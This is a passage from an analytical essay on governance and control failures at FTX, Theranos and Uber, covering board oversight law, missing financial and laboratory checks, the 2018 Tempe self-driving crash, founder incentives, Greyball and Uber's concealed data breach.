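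| Information | Letting the compliance staff, an ombudsman or the internal auditor go straight to the board's audit committee, bypassing the chief executive |
| Time | An oversight committee, for example on ethics and culture, that could meet the executives responsible for compliance, personnel and risk |
| Power | An independent chair, and a review of which of Kalanick's duties to share or give to others |

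The proposal on information was probably the most valuable, because it would give the board a source that the chief executive didn't control, which the directors of Theranos never had. Covington also wanted a chief operating officer who would be a full partner to Kalanick, and executive pay that depended partly on ethical conduct. One senior executive would oversee the reforms and report directly to the board, with the first report due within three months.

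Some of Covington's advice to Uber was very basic. It told the company to require receipts from staff at every level before reimbursing their expenses, which suggests that some people had been claiming without them. Other advice was rather weak. Covington said the board "should consider" an independent chair and "should evaluate" whether to reassign some of Kalanick's duties, so the directors could accept both recommendations without changing anything.

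The bigger limitation was the scope Uber set for Covington's review, which covered harassment, discrimination, retaliation and diversity but not the Greyball software, the files from Waymo or the safety of the self-driving test cars. A stronger audit committee might have helped with all three omitted issues, but a committee on ethics and culture would have had little reason to ask how engineers tested whether a car could detect pedestrians.

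### What changed at Uber afterwards

Kalanick resigned as chief executive a week after the recommendations came out, so the board no longer had to decide which of his duties to take away. The SoftBank deal then enlarged the board, changed the voting rules, and let Benchmark sell some of its shares. Uber disclosed the 2016 data theft only after Kalanick had resigned. After going public in 2019, the company had to publish audited accounts and follow stock exchange rules on independent directors.

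These were real improvements, but it is hard to credit Covington's list with many of them. Kalanick left under pressure from investors, and the new voting rules came with SoftBank's investment. A company preparing for a listing would have needed more independent directors anyway, and a new chief executive might have disclosed the theft under any board. We cannot know what would have happened without the reforms. Pollman adds that studies have not established that independent directors improve a company's profits or share price, though these studies measure financial performance and provide little evidence about whether such directors prevent disasters.

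The most serious failure, the death of Elaine Herzberg, came nine months after the board adopted the recommendations. They were about a different problem, so her death doesn't show that they were bad. But a board that repairs its oversight of one risk after a scandal may be no better informed about the next risk.

### The duty of oversight

Delaware law, which governs most large American startups, requires directors to watch for problems. In the 1996 Caremark case, shareholders sued the directors of a health-care company that had got into legal trouble over payments to doctors who referred patients to it. The court approved a settlement, and its opinion became the basis for the duty of oversight. Directors must make a good-faith effort to have a system that reports major risks to them, and they must not knowingly ignore its warnings.

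The legal standard for directors is low. A director who sets up a mediocre system and misses something has usually met it, because courts look for bad faith, not poor judgment. Because shareholders sue on the company's behalf, they also generally have to show first that the board could not fairly decide whether to bring the case. Daeryun Law's *Governance Policies* explains that courts dismiss most of these claims early.

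Marchand v. Barnhill (2019) is the best-known exception. Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, had a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Its board had no committee and no system of its own for monitoring food safety. Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder's lawsuit against the directors go ahead, without finding that they had broken their duty. Managers had food-safety procedures, but the court thought the board of a company that sells only food had to make some effort of its own to monitor safety. *Red Flags and Caremark* calls the decision a landmark expansion of directors' liability, and more lawsuits followed.

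The accuracy of blood tests was at least as important to Theranos as food safety was to Blue Bell. A shareholder could have argued that directors who heard about the laboratory only from Holmes had no system for monitoring it. The directors' obvious defence would have been that the company had a medical advisory board. But the Blue Bell decision came nine months after Theranos dissolved, and no court has ruled on the question.

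Private startups rarely face such claims. In *What to Do About Poor Corporate Governance at Unicorns* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (unicorns are startups worth $1 billion or more), Washburn University law professor Amy Deen Westbrook blames the high threshold, the difficult procedure and the courts' general reluctance to second-guess business decisions. Shareholders of a private company also have less public information to build a case on, although they can ask to inspect its records. Any money they win goes to the company, so they gain little if it has already collapsed.

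The duty protects people outside the company even less. Directors owe it to the company and its shareholders, so a Theranos patient who received a false result could not have sued them for breaching it. The company behind FTX's main exchange was registered in Antigua, so Delaware's rules for directors didn't apply to it.

### Can directors catch a determined liar?

Directors supervise part-time and have to rely on what executives tell them, and some executives lie very well. In Business Insider's *The reporter who broke the Theranos saga wide open pinpoints the moment*, Carreyrou says that Holmes lied to her own board. MedCity News reported that the investors' lawsuit made the same allegation and also alleged that the company had hidden its purchases of commercial laboratory equipment. If that is right, it seems harsh to blame a director such as a retired admiral for not detecting the deception.

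The defence that directors could not have detected the deception is weaker than it seems. It barely applies to FTX's main exchange, which had no independent directors to deceive, and not much more to Uber, where newspapers were reporting many of the problems by early 2017. At Theranos, Tevanian, whose field was software, still became suspicious within about a year by comparing forecasts with deals and noticing that the demonstrations never improved. Esquivel's evidence later persuaded the whole board. Shultz and Roughead still asked no questions after a national newspaper had published the allegations, when they no longer had to detect anything themselves.

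Directors also don't have to judge whether an executive is lying if they can get evidence that the executive doesn't control. Suppose one Theranos result in ten was badly wrong. The directors could have asked thirty volunteers to give two blood samples each, one for Theranos and one for an ordinary laboratory. The chance that at least one of the thirty Theranos results would be badly wrong is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. A single mismatch might be the other laboratory's mistake, so the directors would have had to repeat the test, but this would have cost very little for a company valued at $9 billion. Mattis's plan for the Navy was a more elaborate version of this test.

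A clever fraudster might still have cheated on the test, and refusing it would have been easier. But the directors would have learned something from a refusal, and they could have resigned over it even without the votes to dismiss Holmes. A resignation helps others only if the director explains it. Tevanian had worked out more than most, but he left without publicly warning later investors.

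## Missing finance, laboratory and vehicle-safety controls

Directors can look at a company's routine checks, such as a reconciled ledger or a quality-control log, instead of relying on the chief executive's word. FTX had hardly any of these. Theranos's laboratory had the posts and paperwork that federal rules required, but inspectors found that many didn't work. Uber's self-driving unit employed more than a thousand people but had no manager whose sole job was to assess the risks of testing cars on public roads.

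### How customers' money left FTX

Most of the evidence about FTX's controls comes from Ray and his team. A month after his sworn declaration, Ray told Congress that Alameda could borrow the exchange's funds without any effective limit (Ray, 2022, *Testimony of Mr. John J. Ray III*). In April 2023, his team published an interim report that drew on more than a million documents and interviews with 19 former employees, according to CryptoPotato. Like Ray's declaration, the report gives the new management's side, but it quotes Bankman-Fried's messages.

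An exchange normally pools its customers' coins and keeps a ledger of what it owes each of them. It may also lend customers money to trade with, and it protects itself by selling their holdings if prices move against them. Suppose a trader puts in $100, borrows $200 and buys $300 worth of coins. If the coins fall to $220, she has only $20 left after the debt, and the exchange's software automatically sells the coins, which traders call liquidation. If the software didn't sell until the coins were worth $150, $50 of the loan would remain unpaid. Her account would then be negative, and the exchange would have to cover the $50 itself or leave other customers short.

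FTX's software exempted Alameda from rules it applied to other customers. The Block's *‘Hubris’, hot wallets and missing millions* (2023) reported that one change to the code let Alameda trade and withdraw assets regardless of its balance, and another exempted it from liquidation. Nishad Singh, the head of engineering, made the two changes about a week apart, according to CryptoPotato. Alameda had a back door into FTX from July 31, 2019, within three months of the exchange's opening, yet Bankman-Fried wrote on Twitter that Alameda's account was "just like everyone else's". The code let Alameda borrow up to $65 billion, more than four times the roughly $15 billion of assets that Bankman-Fried said the platform held at the end of 2021.

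FTX kept Alameda's exemption from liquidation secret. Alameda was a market maker, meaning it continually offered to buy and sell so that other customers had someone to trade with. Liquidating it during a brief fall in prices could have disrupted trading for everyone, so FTX might have had an innocent reason for the exemption. But a lender with that worry would normally set a limit that the borrower could repay, take collateral, and tell its other customers about the arrangement.

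Alameda used customers' money to trade with borrowed funds, which exposed it to huge losses, and placed funds on other exchanges that Ray called inherently unsafe. From late 2021 through 2022 the FTX group also spent about $5 billion on businesses and investments, many of which may have been worth far less than it paid, on top of its loans to insiders. That figure covers the whole group, so not every dollar came from customers. Ordinary controls could have stopped or exposed the flow at several points:

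| Step | What happened at FTX | Control that was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the software | Engineers secretly exempted Alameda from the rules | Review of code changes by someone independent of the trading firm |
| Lending | Alameda could borrow almost without limit | A credit limit and collateral, set by a risk officer |
| Falling prices | The software did not liquidate Alameda | A daily list of negative accounts, sent to the risk officer |
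| Withdrawal | Alameda could take out more than it owned | A second person's approval for large transfers |
| Bookkeeping | Nobody compared coins owed with coins held each day | Daily reconciliation |
| Spending | Supervisors approved payments with emojis | A finance department that checks each request against a contract |

Daily reconciliation of customer balances against wallets would probably have revealed the most. If an exchange's ledger shows that it owes customers 10,000 bitcoins and its wallets hold 7,000, a checker can see that 3,000 are missing without understanding the code or suspecting anybody. The accounts were no substitute for this check. The main exchange's balance sheet for September 30, 2022, which Ray reproduced, showed total liabilities of about $466 million but left out the coins owed to customers, who later lost about $8 billion.

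FTX had no accounting department and outsourced the work. It also had no accurate list of its bank accounts or who could sign for them. Six days after taking over, Ray could only estimate the group's cash, at about $564 million. *FTX execs 'joked internally' about losing track of millions in assets* (Daniel, 2023) reported that 56 companies in the group had produced no financial statements. Another 35 used QuickBooks, a program for small businesses, along with a jumble of spreadsheets and chat messages. Transfers of tens of millions of dollars were approved with emojis. Company money was also used to buy homes in the Bahamas, and official records listed some of them under the names of employees and advisers. When Alameda's staff had to value some of its tokens in June 2022, Bankman-Fried told them to "come up with some numbers".

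FTX's wallets were a separate danger, because even an honest exchange could have lost money by storing coins the way FTX did. A private key is a long string of characters that lets anyone who has it move the coins in a wallet, and no bank can reverse the transfer. Careful exchanges keep most coins in wallets with no internet connection, but FTX kept virtually all of its coins in connected ones, and a single employee could move millions of dollars out of them. The Block reported that FTX stored the key to a wallet holding more than $100 million as unencrypted text. Alameda had labelled the key to another $600 million with four words that didn't indicate what it was for. On the night of the bankruptcy filing, someone stole about $432 million.

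Bankman-Fried could have overruled any of these controls, because nobody could dismiss him, but they would still have made the fraud harder. Ray believed that many employees, including some senior executives, didn't know about the shortfall. A daily reconciliation would have shown it to some of them unless Bankman-Fried cancelled or falsified it.

LedgerX, a derivatives exchange within the group, offers some support for this view. It held a licence from a US regulator, Bankman-Fried and his co-founder Wang did not control access to its coins, and Ray judged it solvent. It held about $303 million of the $564 million in cash he could find. Stricter controls are only one possible explanation, since LedgerX also ran a different business and may have had less worth taking.

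### What inspectors found in the Theranos laboratory

A laboratory checks whether a machine is working by testing control samples whose contents it already knows. Patients' results usually can't show this, because nobody knows the right answers in advance. If a control result falls outside an agreed range, the staff should stop, find the fault and hold back patients' results until they have fixed it.

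Federal rules require this routine, and the federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) inspects laboratories for compliance. Its inspectors visited Theranos's laboratory in Newark, California, in December 2013 and did not return until 2015, according to Fortune (2016). In between, patients depended mainly on the laboratory's own staff to catch errors. The 2015 inspection was partly a routine renewal of the laboratory's certificate and partly a response to complaints. Inspectors reviewed records and written procedures, interviewed staff, and finished their on-site work on November 20.

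The laboratory had not met five major requirements, according to CMS's *Proposed Sanctions* (2016), a letter to Holmes, Balwani and the laboratory's director. One requirement concerned hematology (tests on blood cells and clotting), and another concerned the laboratory's testing systems in general. The other three concerned the work of the director, the technical supervisor and the testing staff.

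CMS had already told Theranos in January 2016 that the hematology failures posed "immediate jeopardy" to patients. The term means that a laboratory's failings have caused serious harm or are likely to, so it must correct them immediately, according to the definition quoted in The Washington Post's *CMS* (2016). The finding was serious, but it doesn't establish that anyone was hurt. Only 95 of more than 17,000 laboratories surveyed had a deficiency of this kind in hematology, according to Business Insider's *'A very damning letter'*.

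The finding covered a test called prothrombin time, Dark Daily (2016) reported. It measures how quickly blood clots, and doctors use it to set doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents clots but can cause dangerous bleeding. Laboratories convert the clotting time into a standard number, the INR:

INR = (patient's clotting time ÷ normal clotting time)^ISI

The exponent, ISI, corrects for the sensitivity of the chemical that starts the clotting, which can differ between batches. Suppose a patient's blood takes 30 seconds to clot, the normal time is 12 seconds, and the correct ISI is 1.3. The INR is then (30/12)^1.3, or about 3.3. That is above the usual target of 2 to 3, so the doctor would consider lowering the dose. A laboratory that wrongly used an ISI of 1.0 would report 2.5, so the patient would stay on too much warfarin.

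These numbers are invented, but Theranos did report INR results based on inaccurate calculations. It took remedial action on September 25, 2015, but didn't start issuing corrected reports until November 10, and CMS could find no explanation for the delay. The laboratory also hadn't shown that it had checked its calculations for other batches of the chemical.

The laboratory also had no quality-control procedure for one version of Theranos's own analyzer, the Edison, before May 15, 2014, although it did run some control samples. The Edison's results were imprecise. Laboratories measure precision by testing the same sample many times and dividing the standard deviation of the results by their average. Theranos's rules had allowed up to 15% for most results. After the inspection, the company submitted new rules that allowed 20%, along with data in which the figures ranged from 18.7% to 63.8%.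 At 63.8%, if the true level of a substance is 100 and the errors follow a bell curve, about a third of the results will be below 36 or above 164.

Theranos told CMS that it was reviewing control results in batches of ten and voiding every patient's result from the period if a batch varied by more than 30% on the same measure. CMS objected that the laboratory had not dealt with specific days when staff reported patients' results despite a failed control. Theranos also listed reports that needed correction without showing that it had sent the corrections.

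Several people at Theranos were officially responsible for catching such errors. One log dated a quality test on a batch of culture medium, a jelly for growing bacteria, to January 14, 2016, four days before the batch arrived. Someone reviewed the log in February and left no sign of having noticed. The director also seemed to have signed a form for verifying new tests before anyone had filled it in. The laboratory's quality reviews had missed a high number of clotted samples for three quarters in a row. In terms of the three lines model, Theranos had a second line, but it wasn't challenging the first.

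The lapses continued during the inspection. In a test for a pregnancy hormone, one control was out of range throughout October 2015, and staff did not run the full set of controls on nine days in November. Theranos decided that no patient needed a corrected report.

According to KQED, Theranos publicly stressed that the jeopardy finding did not apply to the whole laboratory and said it had addressed many of the problems during the inspection. It also appointed a new laboratory director. But CMS rejected its written response in March 2016, partly because it showed "a lack of understanding" of the federal requirements. Theranos had repeatedly promised quarterly audits as a fix for its problems but never explained how anyone would carry them out. In the eventual settlement, CMS reduced the fine to $30,000 and let Theranos keep its certificates, and the company agreed not to own or run a laboratory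 for two years, according to The Scientist's *Theranos in Hot Water with CMS*.

Many of the hematology problems involved ordinary commercial equipment, so they were separate from Holmes's false claims about her own device. The laboratory's patients would have faced much the same danger even if Theranos had never lied to investors.

### The crash in Tempe, second by second

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a lit road in Tempe, at a place with no crosswalk. An Uber test car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself towards her at about 45 mph, with one employee behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, reconstructed what the car's system did. The timings come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental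 Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the system classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | about 44.8 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Standing still, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then travelling along the next lane |
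| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | The operator began to steer |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian crossing the road. It needed an object's previous positions to predict its path, but discarded them whenever it changed the object's classification, so it had to start tracking the path again each time. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber knew that people did this. Its training course for operators used motorized dummies to imitate jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered real ones.

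The design of the automatic braking worsened the effects of the late prediction. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so it limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second cubed. When a situation needed harder braking than that, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It gave no warning when the delay began. If braking within the limits still could not prevent a crash, the software slowed the car only gradually, although harder braking would have softened the impact.

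At 45 mph, a car braking within Uber's limits needs about 42 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds at constant speed. By this rough calculation, the car could have stopped without emergency braking even if the software had predicted Herzberg's path only 2.5 seconds before impact, three seconds after the radar first detected her.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies thought the systems' radars would interfere with each other, and the brakes couldn't prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in a favorable result, so the real system might have done worse.

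The operator was therefore the main safeguard, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent about a third of the drive looking down and looked up only a second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the crash. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgment.

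The operator's inattention was predictable. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times. People who watch a machine perform well for hours tend to stop paying attention, which safety researchers call automation complacency. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had put a second employee in each car, mainly to record unusual events on a laptop. It then had one person both monitor the car and record events, after fitting a tablet that simplified the recording. Fortune (2019) reported that some other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

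Uber had a camera pointing at the operator and a rule against using phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018 its managers caught 18 operators breaking the rule, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. But they rarely looked at the recordings unless someone had reported a problem, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed this operator's recordings. She had received a reward for good performance in the last quarter of 2017.

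Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division or formal safety plan. The head of operations did the work of a safety manager, so the same person ran the test cars and judged whether they were running safely. The accident record gave little warning, because in 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated mode, another vehicle had hit the test car. Rare dangers, such as a pedestrian crossing at night, seldom show up in such a record, so someone has to look for them deliberately.

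### What Uber changed after the crash

Uber stopped all its tests on public roads the next day, closed its Tempe operation in May and commissioned an outside review as well as its own. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it had changed most of the things that had gone wrong:

| At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|
| One operator | Two operators |
| Occasional checks of recordings | Monitoring of the operator's attention in real time |
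| Volvo's emergency braking off | Volvo's emergency braking on |
| A one-second wait before emergency braking | No wait, and hard braking even if it can only soften a crash |
| Previous positions lost at each reclassification | Previous positions kept |
| No provision for jaywalkers | The software can predict that a pedestrian will cross anywhere |
| Tests at up to 45 mph | Tests at up to 25 mph, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh |

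In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it dropped the one-second wait, although it had tested this only at the new, lower speeds. Uber's and Volvo's engineers made the two braking systems work together by changing the frequency of Uber's radars and agreeing on which system had priority. They could presumably have done this before the crash if someone had required it.

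The NTSB found that Uber's new supervision and its plan for a safety management system, a company-wide process for finding and reducing risks, only began to address the organizational failings. It asked Uber to finish putting the system in place.

### Why one checklist would not have caught all three

A director who asked FTX for a list of its bank accounts, or for the name of its chief risk officer, might have learned within an afternoon that something was badly wrong. Similar questions would have revealed little at Theranos, which could have named a laboratory director and produced written procedures and signed logs. To find the problem there, someone had to read the logs and notice that a test was recorded as happening before the delivery.

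At Uber the gap was even harder to see, because each decision had a sensible explanation. Engineers switched off Volvo's automatic braking to avoid interference and delayed their own to avoid false alarms, and managers removed the second operator because a tablet had made the work easier. If a hypothetical car had three independent safeguards that each failed once in a hundred emergencies, all three would fail together once in a million. With two removed, the car would fail once in a hundred, even though the remaining safeguard worked as well as before. Real safeguards are seldom fully independent, but the reasoning still applies, so someone has to keep track of how many are left, and nobody at Uber had that job.

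The companies also differed in who benefited from the gaps. Bankman-Fried relied on FTX's lack of controls. Proper quality control at Theranos would have exposed the Edison's weaknesses, though a misdated log looks more like carelessness than concealment. Nobody at Uber gained from a car that couldn't recognize a pedestrian, which may be why the company could fix so much in nine months.

Founder control is also a weaker explanation for the crash. Kalanick ran Uber when the self-driving unit started in 2015, so he shares responsibility for how it was built. But the unit removed the second operator from its test cars in September and October 2017, about three months after he resigned and the board adopted Covington's reforms. Uber told investigators that having one operator per car let it put more test cars on the road.

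## How growth targets led to risks being taken and hidden

Uber's self-driving unit removed the second operator from its test cars. The desire to put more cars on the road was enough to lead to this more dangerous arrangement, without anyone having to order staff to accept more danger.

Companies usually set growth targets for sensible reasons. Most young companies spend more than they earn, so they need new money by a certain date. Suppose a company has $60 million and spends $5 million a month. Its money will last a year, but raising more may take four months, so it needs impressive results within eight. A six-week safety check would use up about a sixth of that time. Investors are often in a hurry too. Aran and Packin's *Due Diligence Dilemma* (2025), a study of venture funds' checks on companies after FTX's collapse, argues that funds have reason to invest fast and rely on each other's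 research, partly to keep a founder-friendly reputation.

A launch date promised to a partner adds to the pressure, because a missed date is obvious at once, while a poorly tested product may cause no visible trouble for months. The staff who could report problems often own shares, and bad news just before a funding round lowers the shares' value. In some markets a company also fears that a rival will launch first. Passengers prefer the taxi app with the shortest wait and drivers prefer the one with the most passengers, so a small early lead can grow quickly.

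### A gamble that pays only the founder

A fund that owns stakes in forty companies may want each of them to take more risk than its founders want. When a company is doing badly, the investors' liquidation preference can reverse this, so that the founders want to gamble and the investors don't.

In this invented example, the investors have a right to the first $400 million from any sale. They can give up that right and take 70% of the shares instead, which they will do if it pays them more. The founder owns the other 30%. If she runs the company honestly and carefully, it will sell for exactly $400 million. She can instead take a gamble that has a 15% chance of making the company worth $2 billion and an 85% chance of leaving it worthless.

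| | Company's value | Investors get | Founder gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest plan | $400 million | $400 million | nothing |
| Gamble succeeds (15%) | $2 billion | $1.4 billion | $600 million |
| Gamble fails (85%) | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Gamble, on average | $300 million | $210 million | $90 million |

On average, the gamble costs the investors $190 million and gives the founder $90 million, a net loss of $100 million. She therefore has a reason to take it and to hide it from the investors, who would stop her if they knew.

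This can happen even if the honest plan yields more than $400 million. If it yielded $450 million, she would get $50 million, which is still less than the $90 million she would get on average from the gamble. A founder who cared only about her average payout would choose the honest plan only if it yielded more than $490 million, although the gamble is worse for the company as a whole whenever the honest plan yields more than $300 million.

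The example assumes that she decides alone, and it leaves out her salary, her reputation and the risk of prison. Even a very cautious founder would do better by gambling if the safe plan pays her nothing, because she has no money to lose. Broughman and Wansley argue that founders are reluctant to gamble because they can't spread their risk. That reluctance matters at $450 million, where she would be giving up a certain $50 million for a 15% chance of $600 million.

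Investors with a preference can make the opposite mistake. Suppose the gamble had a 50% chance of $1 billion. It would be worth $500 million on average, more than the honest plan. But the investors' part would average only $350 million, so they would rather sell for $400 million. Sanga and Talley, who model these contracts, likewise show that both kinds of shareholder can have reasons not to maximise a company's value.

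Holmes ended up in something like the position of the founder in the invented example, since the investors' liquidation preference would have left her with nothing unless Theranos sold for a very large sum. According to the SEC's complaint (2018), she had never sold any of her Theranos stock, so she could not have been lying in order to cash out quickly. The invented example can supply a motive but can't show how often founders act on it. *Venture Fraud* (Dyck, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses data on fraud cases to test whether founder-friendly terms are associated with fraud.

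### FTX's purchases with other people's money

FTX's customers resembled the investors in this example, except that they had never agreed to take a risk and would not receive the 70%. A customer who deposited $100 could get back at most $100, while the owners would keep any profit they made by using the deposit. Bankman-Fried owned most of both FTX and Alameda, so most of that profit would have been his.

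The group used customers' money for some of the $5 billion of businesses and investments it bought from late 2021 onward. Even good investments of this kind are dangerous for an exchange, because they can take months to sell. If an exchange owes customers $10 billion and has put $3 billion of that into shares of private companies, it has only $7 billion on hand. It could not pay customers who asked for $8 billion in one week, even if the shares were still worth what it paid for them.

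Growth targets explain less at FTX than at the other two companies. No outside investor had the votes to impose a target on Bankman-Fried. The exchange had also given Alameda its back door to customers' money in July 2019, more than two years before most of this spending. The purchases then increased the shortfall in customers' accounts.

### The Theranos launch at Walgreens

Theranos nearly ran out of money in 2009. Balwani guaranteed a line of credit and became Theranos's president. The company's existing analyzer could process only one sample at a time and perform only immunochemistry, a method that uses antibodies to detect substances in the blood. Engineers were starting work on a successor, the miniLab, which was supposed to handle several methods.

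Early in 2010, before the miniLab was finished, Holmes and Balwani began seeking contracts with Walgreens and a national grocery chain. The SEC's complaint, which calls Walgreens "Pharmacy A", alleges that Theranos promised to be ready to test blood on its own analyzer in Walgreens stores by the end of that year. Holmes told Walgreens that the analyzer could do about 90% of the tests that a large central laboratory offered, and that the military already had it on helicopters. Walgreens signed in July and the grocery chain in September.

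The miniLab was far from ready by the end of 2010. Walgreens executives also worried that the device might need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 2012 Theranos and Walgreens therefore agreed on a slower, two-phase plan. Theranos would first test samples on miniLabs in its own central laboratories, and put the machines in stores only after regulators approved them. The first phase was due to start in September 2013.

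As the date approached, the miniLab still could not run patients' tests. Theranos had not finished building the other testing methods into it or done the scientific checks that any of its tests required. In July 2013 Holmes and Balwani asked the engineers to modify other manufacturers' analyzers, which normally needed blood from a vein, so that they could handle the tiny samples from a finger prick. The scientists had about two months to prepare as many tests as they could. The launch went ahead in September, and at its height the company handled its menu of more than 200 tests like this:

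| How Theranos ran the test | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| On the miniLab, the device it had promised | 0 |
| On its older analyzer | 12 |
| On other makers' analyzers, modified for finger-prick samples | about 50 to 60 |
| On standard commercial machines, or at outside laboratories | more than 100 |

Laboratories routinely buy analyzers from other companies, so the last row describes an ordinary business. Holmes could have told Walgreens that the miniLab was late and offered conventional testing until it was ready. Instead, according to the complaint, she showed Walgreens executives a room full of miniLabs inside the clinical laboratory, although the machines were only for research. When the executives gave finger-prick samples that summer, Theranos secretly ran some of the tests on the modified analyzers.

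Theranos was short of cash, which helps explain why Holmes didn't admit the delay. In late 2013 the company had about $30 million, enough for a few months. At the end of the year Walgreens agreed to bring forward part of a $100 million "innovation fee" meant to help Theranos expand to more stores. The SEC alleges that Walgreens would not have done so had it known that other companies made most of the machines Theranos was using.

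After the launch, Theranos had new promises to keep. By late 2014 the expansion had stalled, partly because Walgreens was unhappy that so few customers were having their blood taken by finger prick. In December the two companies discussed having Theranos simply rent space in the stores. Meanwhile, investors were reading forecasts that assumed 800 or 900 Walgreens stores by the end of 2015. Holmes also told them that Theranos would open in more than 100 of the grocery chain's stores in January, although Theranos and the chain had stopped talking by August. Forecasts from October 2014 included $95 million of revenue that year from drug companies, hospitals and doctors' offices, but Theranos had no revenue from any of them. When some investors tried the service in a Walgreens store, Holmes had employees remove any tests from their orders that the company couldn't do with a finger prick.

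Holmes settled the SEC's case without admitting these allegations, but the later verdict that she defrauded investors broadly supports them. The role of the deadline is less clear. She was making the false claim about military helicopters in 2010, three years before the launch, so the rush of 2013 can't have started her dishonesty. She had also offered the dates herself. It seems more likely that each promise brought in money or credibility that Theranos would have lost by admitting the truth, so the truth became harder to admit.

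### Entering cities without permission

Uber made a different bet, that cities would change their taxi laws once enough people used its service. Broughman and Wansley list defying regulators among the unusual risks that startups now take. Officials in Portland, Oregon, had watched Uber and its rival Lyft defy regulators elsewhere in 2012 and 2013, according to the Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017), which resulted from the city's investigation into Uber.

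Uber began operating in Portland in December 2014 without permits. On the evening of December 5, a city official stood outside a concert hall and booked four Uber cars within half an hour. All four drivers cancelled. Inspectors catch unlicensed drivers by posing as customers, and Uber had found a way to recognise the inspectors.

The software that did this, Greyball, picked out likely officials from clues in their accounts. Fortune (2017) reported that Uber could ignore or cancel requests from places near enforcement agencies, or from accounts whose credit cards seemed to belong to government workers. The app could also tell these people that no cars were available. Consumerist's *Uber Also Used ‘Greyball’ Software To Evade City Transportation Officials* (2017) reported that some saw "ghost" cars on the map, which could not respond to requests and hid where the real ones were.

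In Portland, Uber tagged 17 accounts, 16 of which belonged to government officials, and refused 29 requests from enforcement officers in two weeks. It used the same methods in Boston and Las Vegas, and in several other countries. Uber said it had created the program, called Greyball, to prevent fraud and protect drivers, Fortune (2017) reported. That is partly plausible, because competitors had threatened Uber's drivers with violence in some countries. A company has good reason to hide a driver's location from an attacker, but the same software can hide it from an inspector. Uber's general counsel, its top lawyer, had approved Greyball, according to the Portland Bureau of Transportation, which cited The New York Times, so this use wasn't the work of a few employees acting alone.

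Portland sued within days of the launch, and Uber agreed to stop on December 21. The city let it return for a trial period in April 2015, under rules that expressly banned companies from blocking officials. Uber removed the tags that day. The public learned of Greyball only in March 2017, and Uber then promised to stop using it against regulators. Portland imposed no fine over the software. In May 2017 Reuters reported a federal criminal investigation.

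The city also investigated whether Uber had resumed the practice after 2015. Inspectors can check cars waiting at the airport without using the app. If Uber had been sending its best drivers to officials who booked through the app, those drivers would have done better in inspections than the ones at the airport. The two groups failed at similar rates and for similar reasons, which is fairly good evidence that the practice had ended, though the bureau acknowledged that it could not prove this.

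### The data theft that Uber hid for a year

In 2014 a hacker found an access key to Uber's storage on Amazon's servers in code on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work, and used it to take personal information about some 50,000 drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began to investigate Uber's data security and asked for details of any other unauthorised access.

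In April 2015, Uber hired Joseph Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor who had specialised in computer crime, as chief security officer. He supervised some of Uber's answers to the FTC and testified to it under oath on November 4, 2016. Ten days later, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges*, hackers emailed him to say that they had broken in again. They had found the same kind of password in Uber's private GitHub account and copied about 57 million user records and 600,000 driver's licence numbers. They wanted money to delete the data.

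Sullivan told a subordinate that they "can't let this get out". He paid the hackers through Uber's bug bounty program, which rewards outside researchers for reporting security flaws. Uber sent $100,000 in bitcoin that December, although the program's nominal limit was $10,000, according to court papers quoted by ASIS International. In return, the hackers signed a confidentiality agreement that falsely described them as researchers who had taken no data. They first signed with false names, then signed again with their real ones after Uber identified them in January 2017.

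The security staff kept the theft from almost everyone who should have known about it. Sullivan told Kalanick that the hackers had signed but didn't tell Uber's general counsel, according to the Ninth Circuit's ruling on his appeal, *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (2025). He also approved new statements to the FTC that Uber encrypted such data, although the theft had just shown that some of it was unencrypted. When Kalanick's successor, Dara Khosrowshahi, asked about the theft in autumn 2017, Sullivan gave him a false account. Khosrowshahi found out the truth, fired him and disclosed the theft that November.

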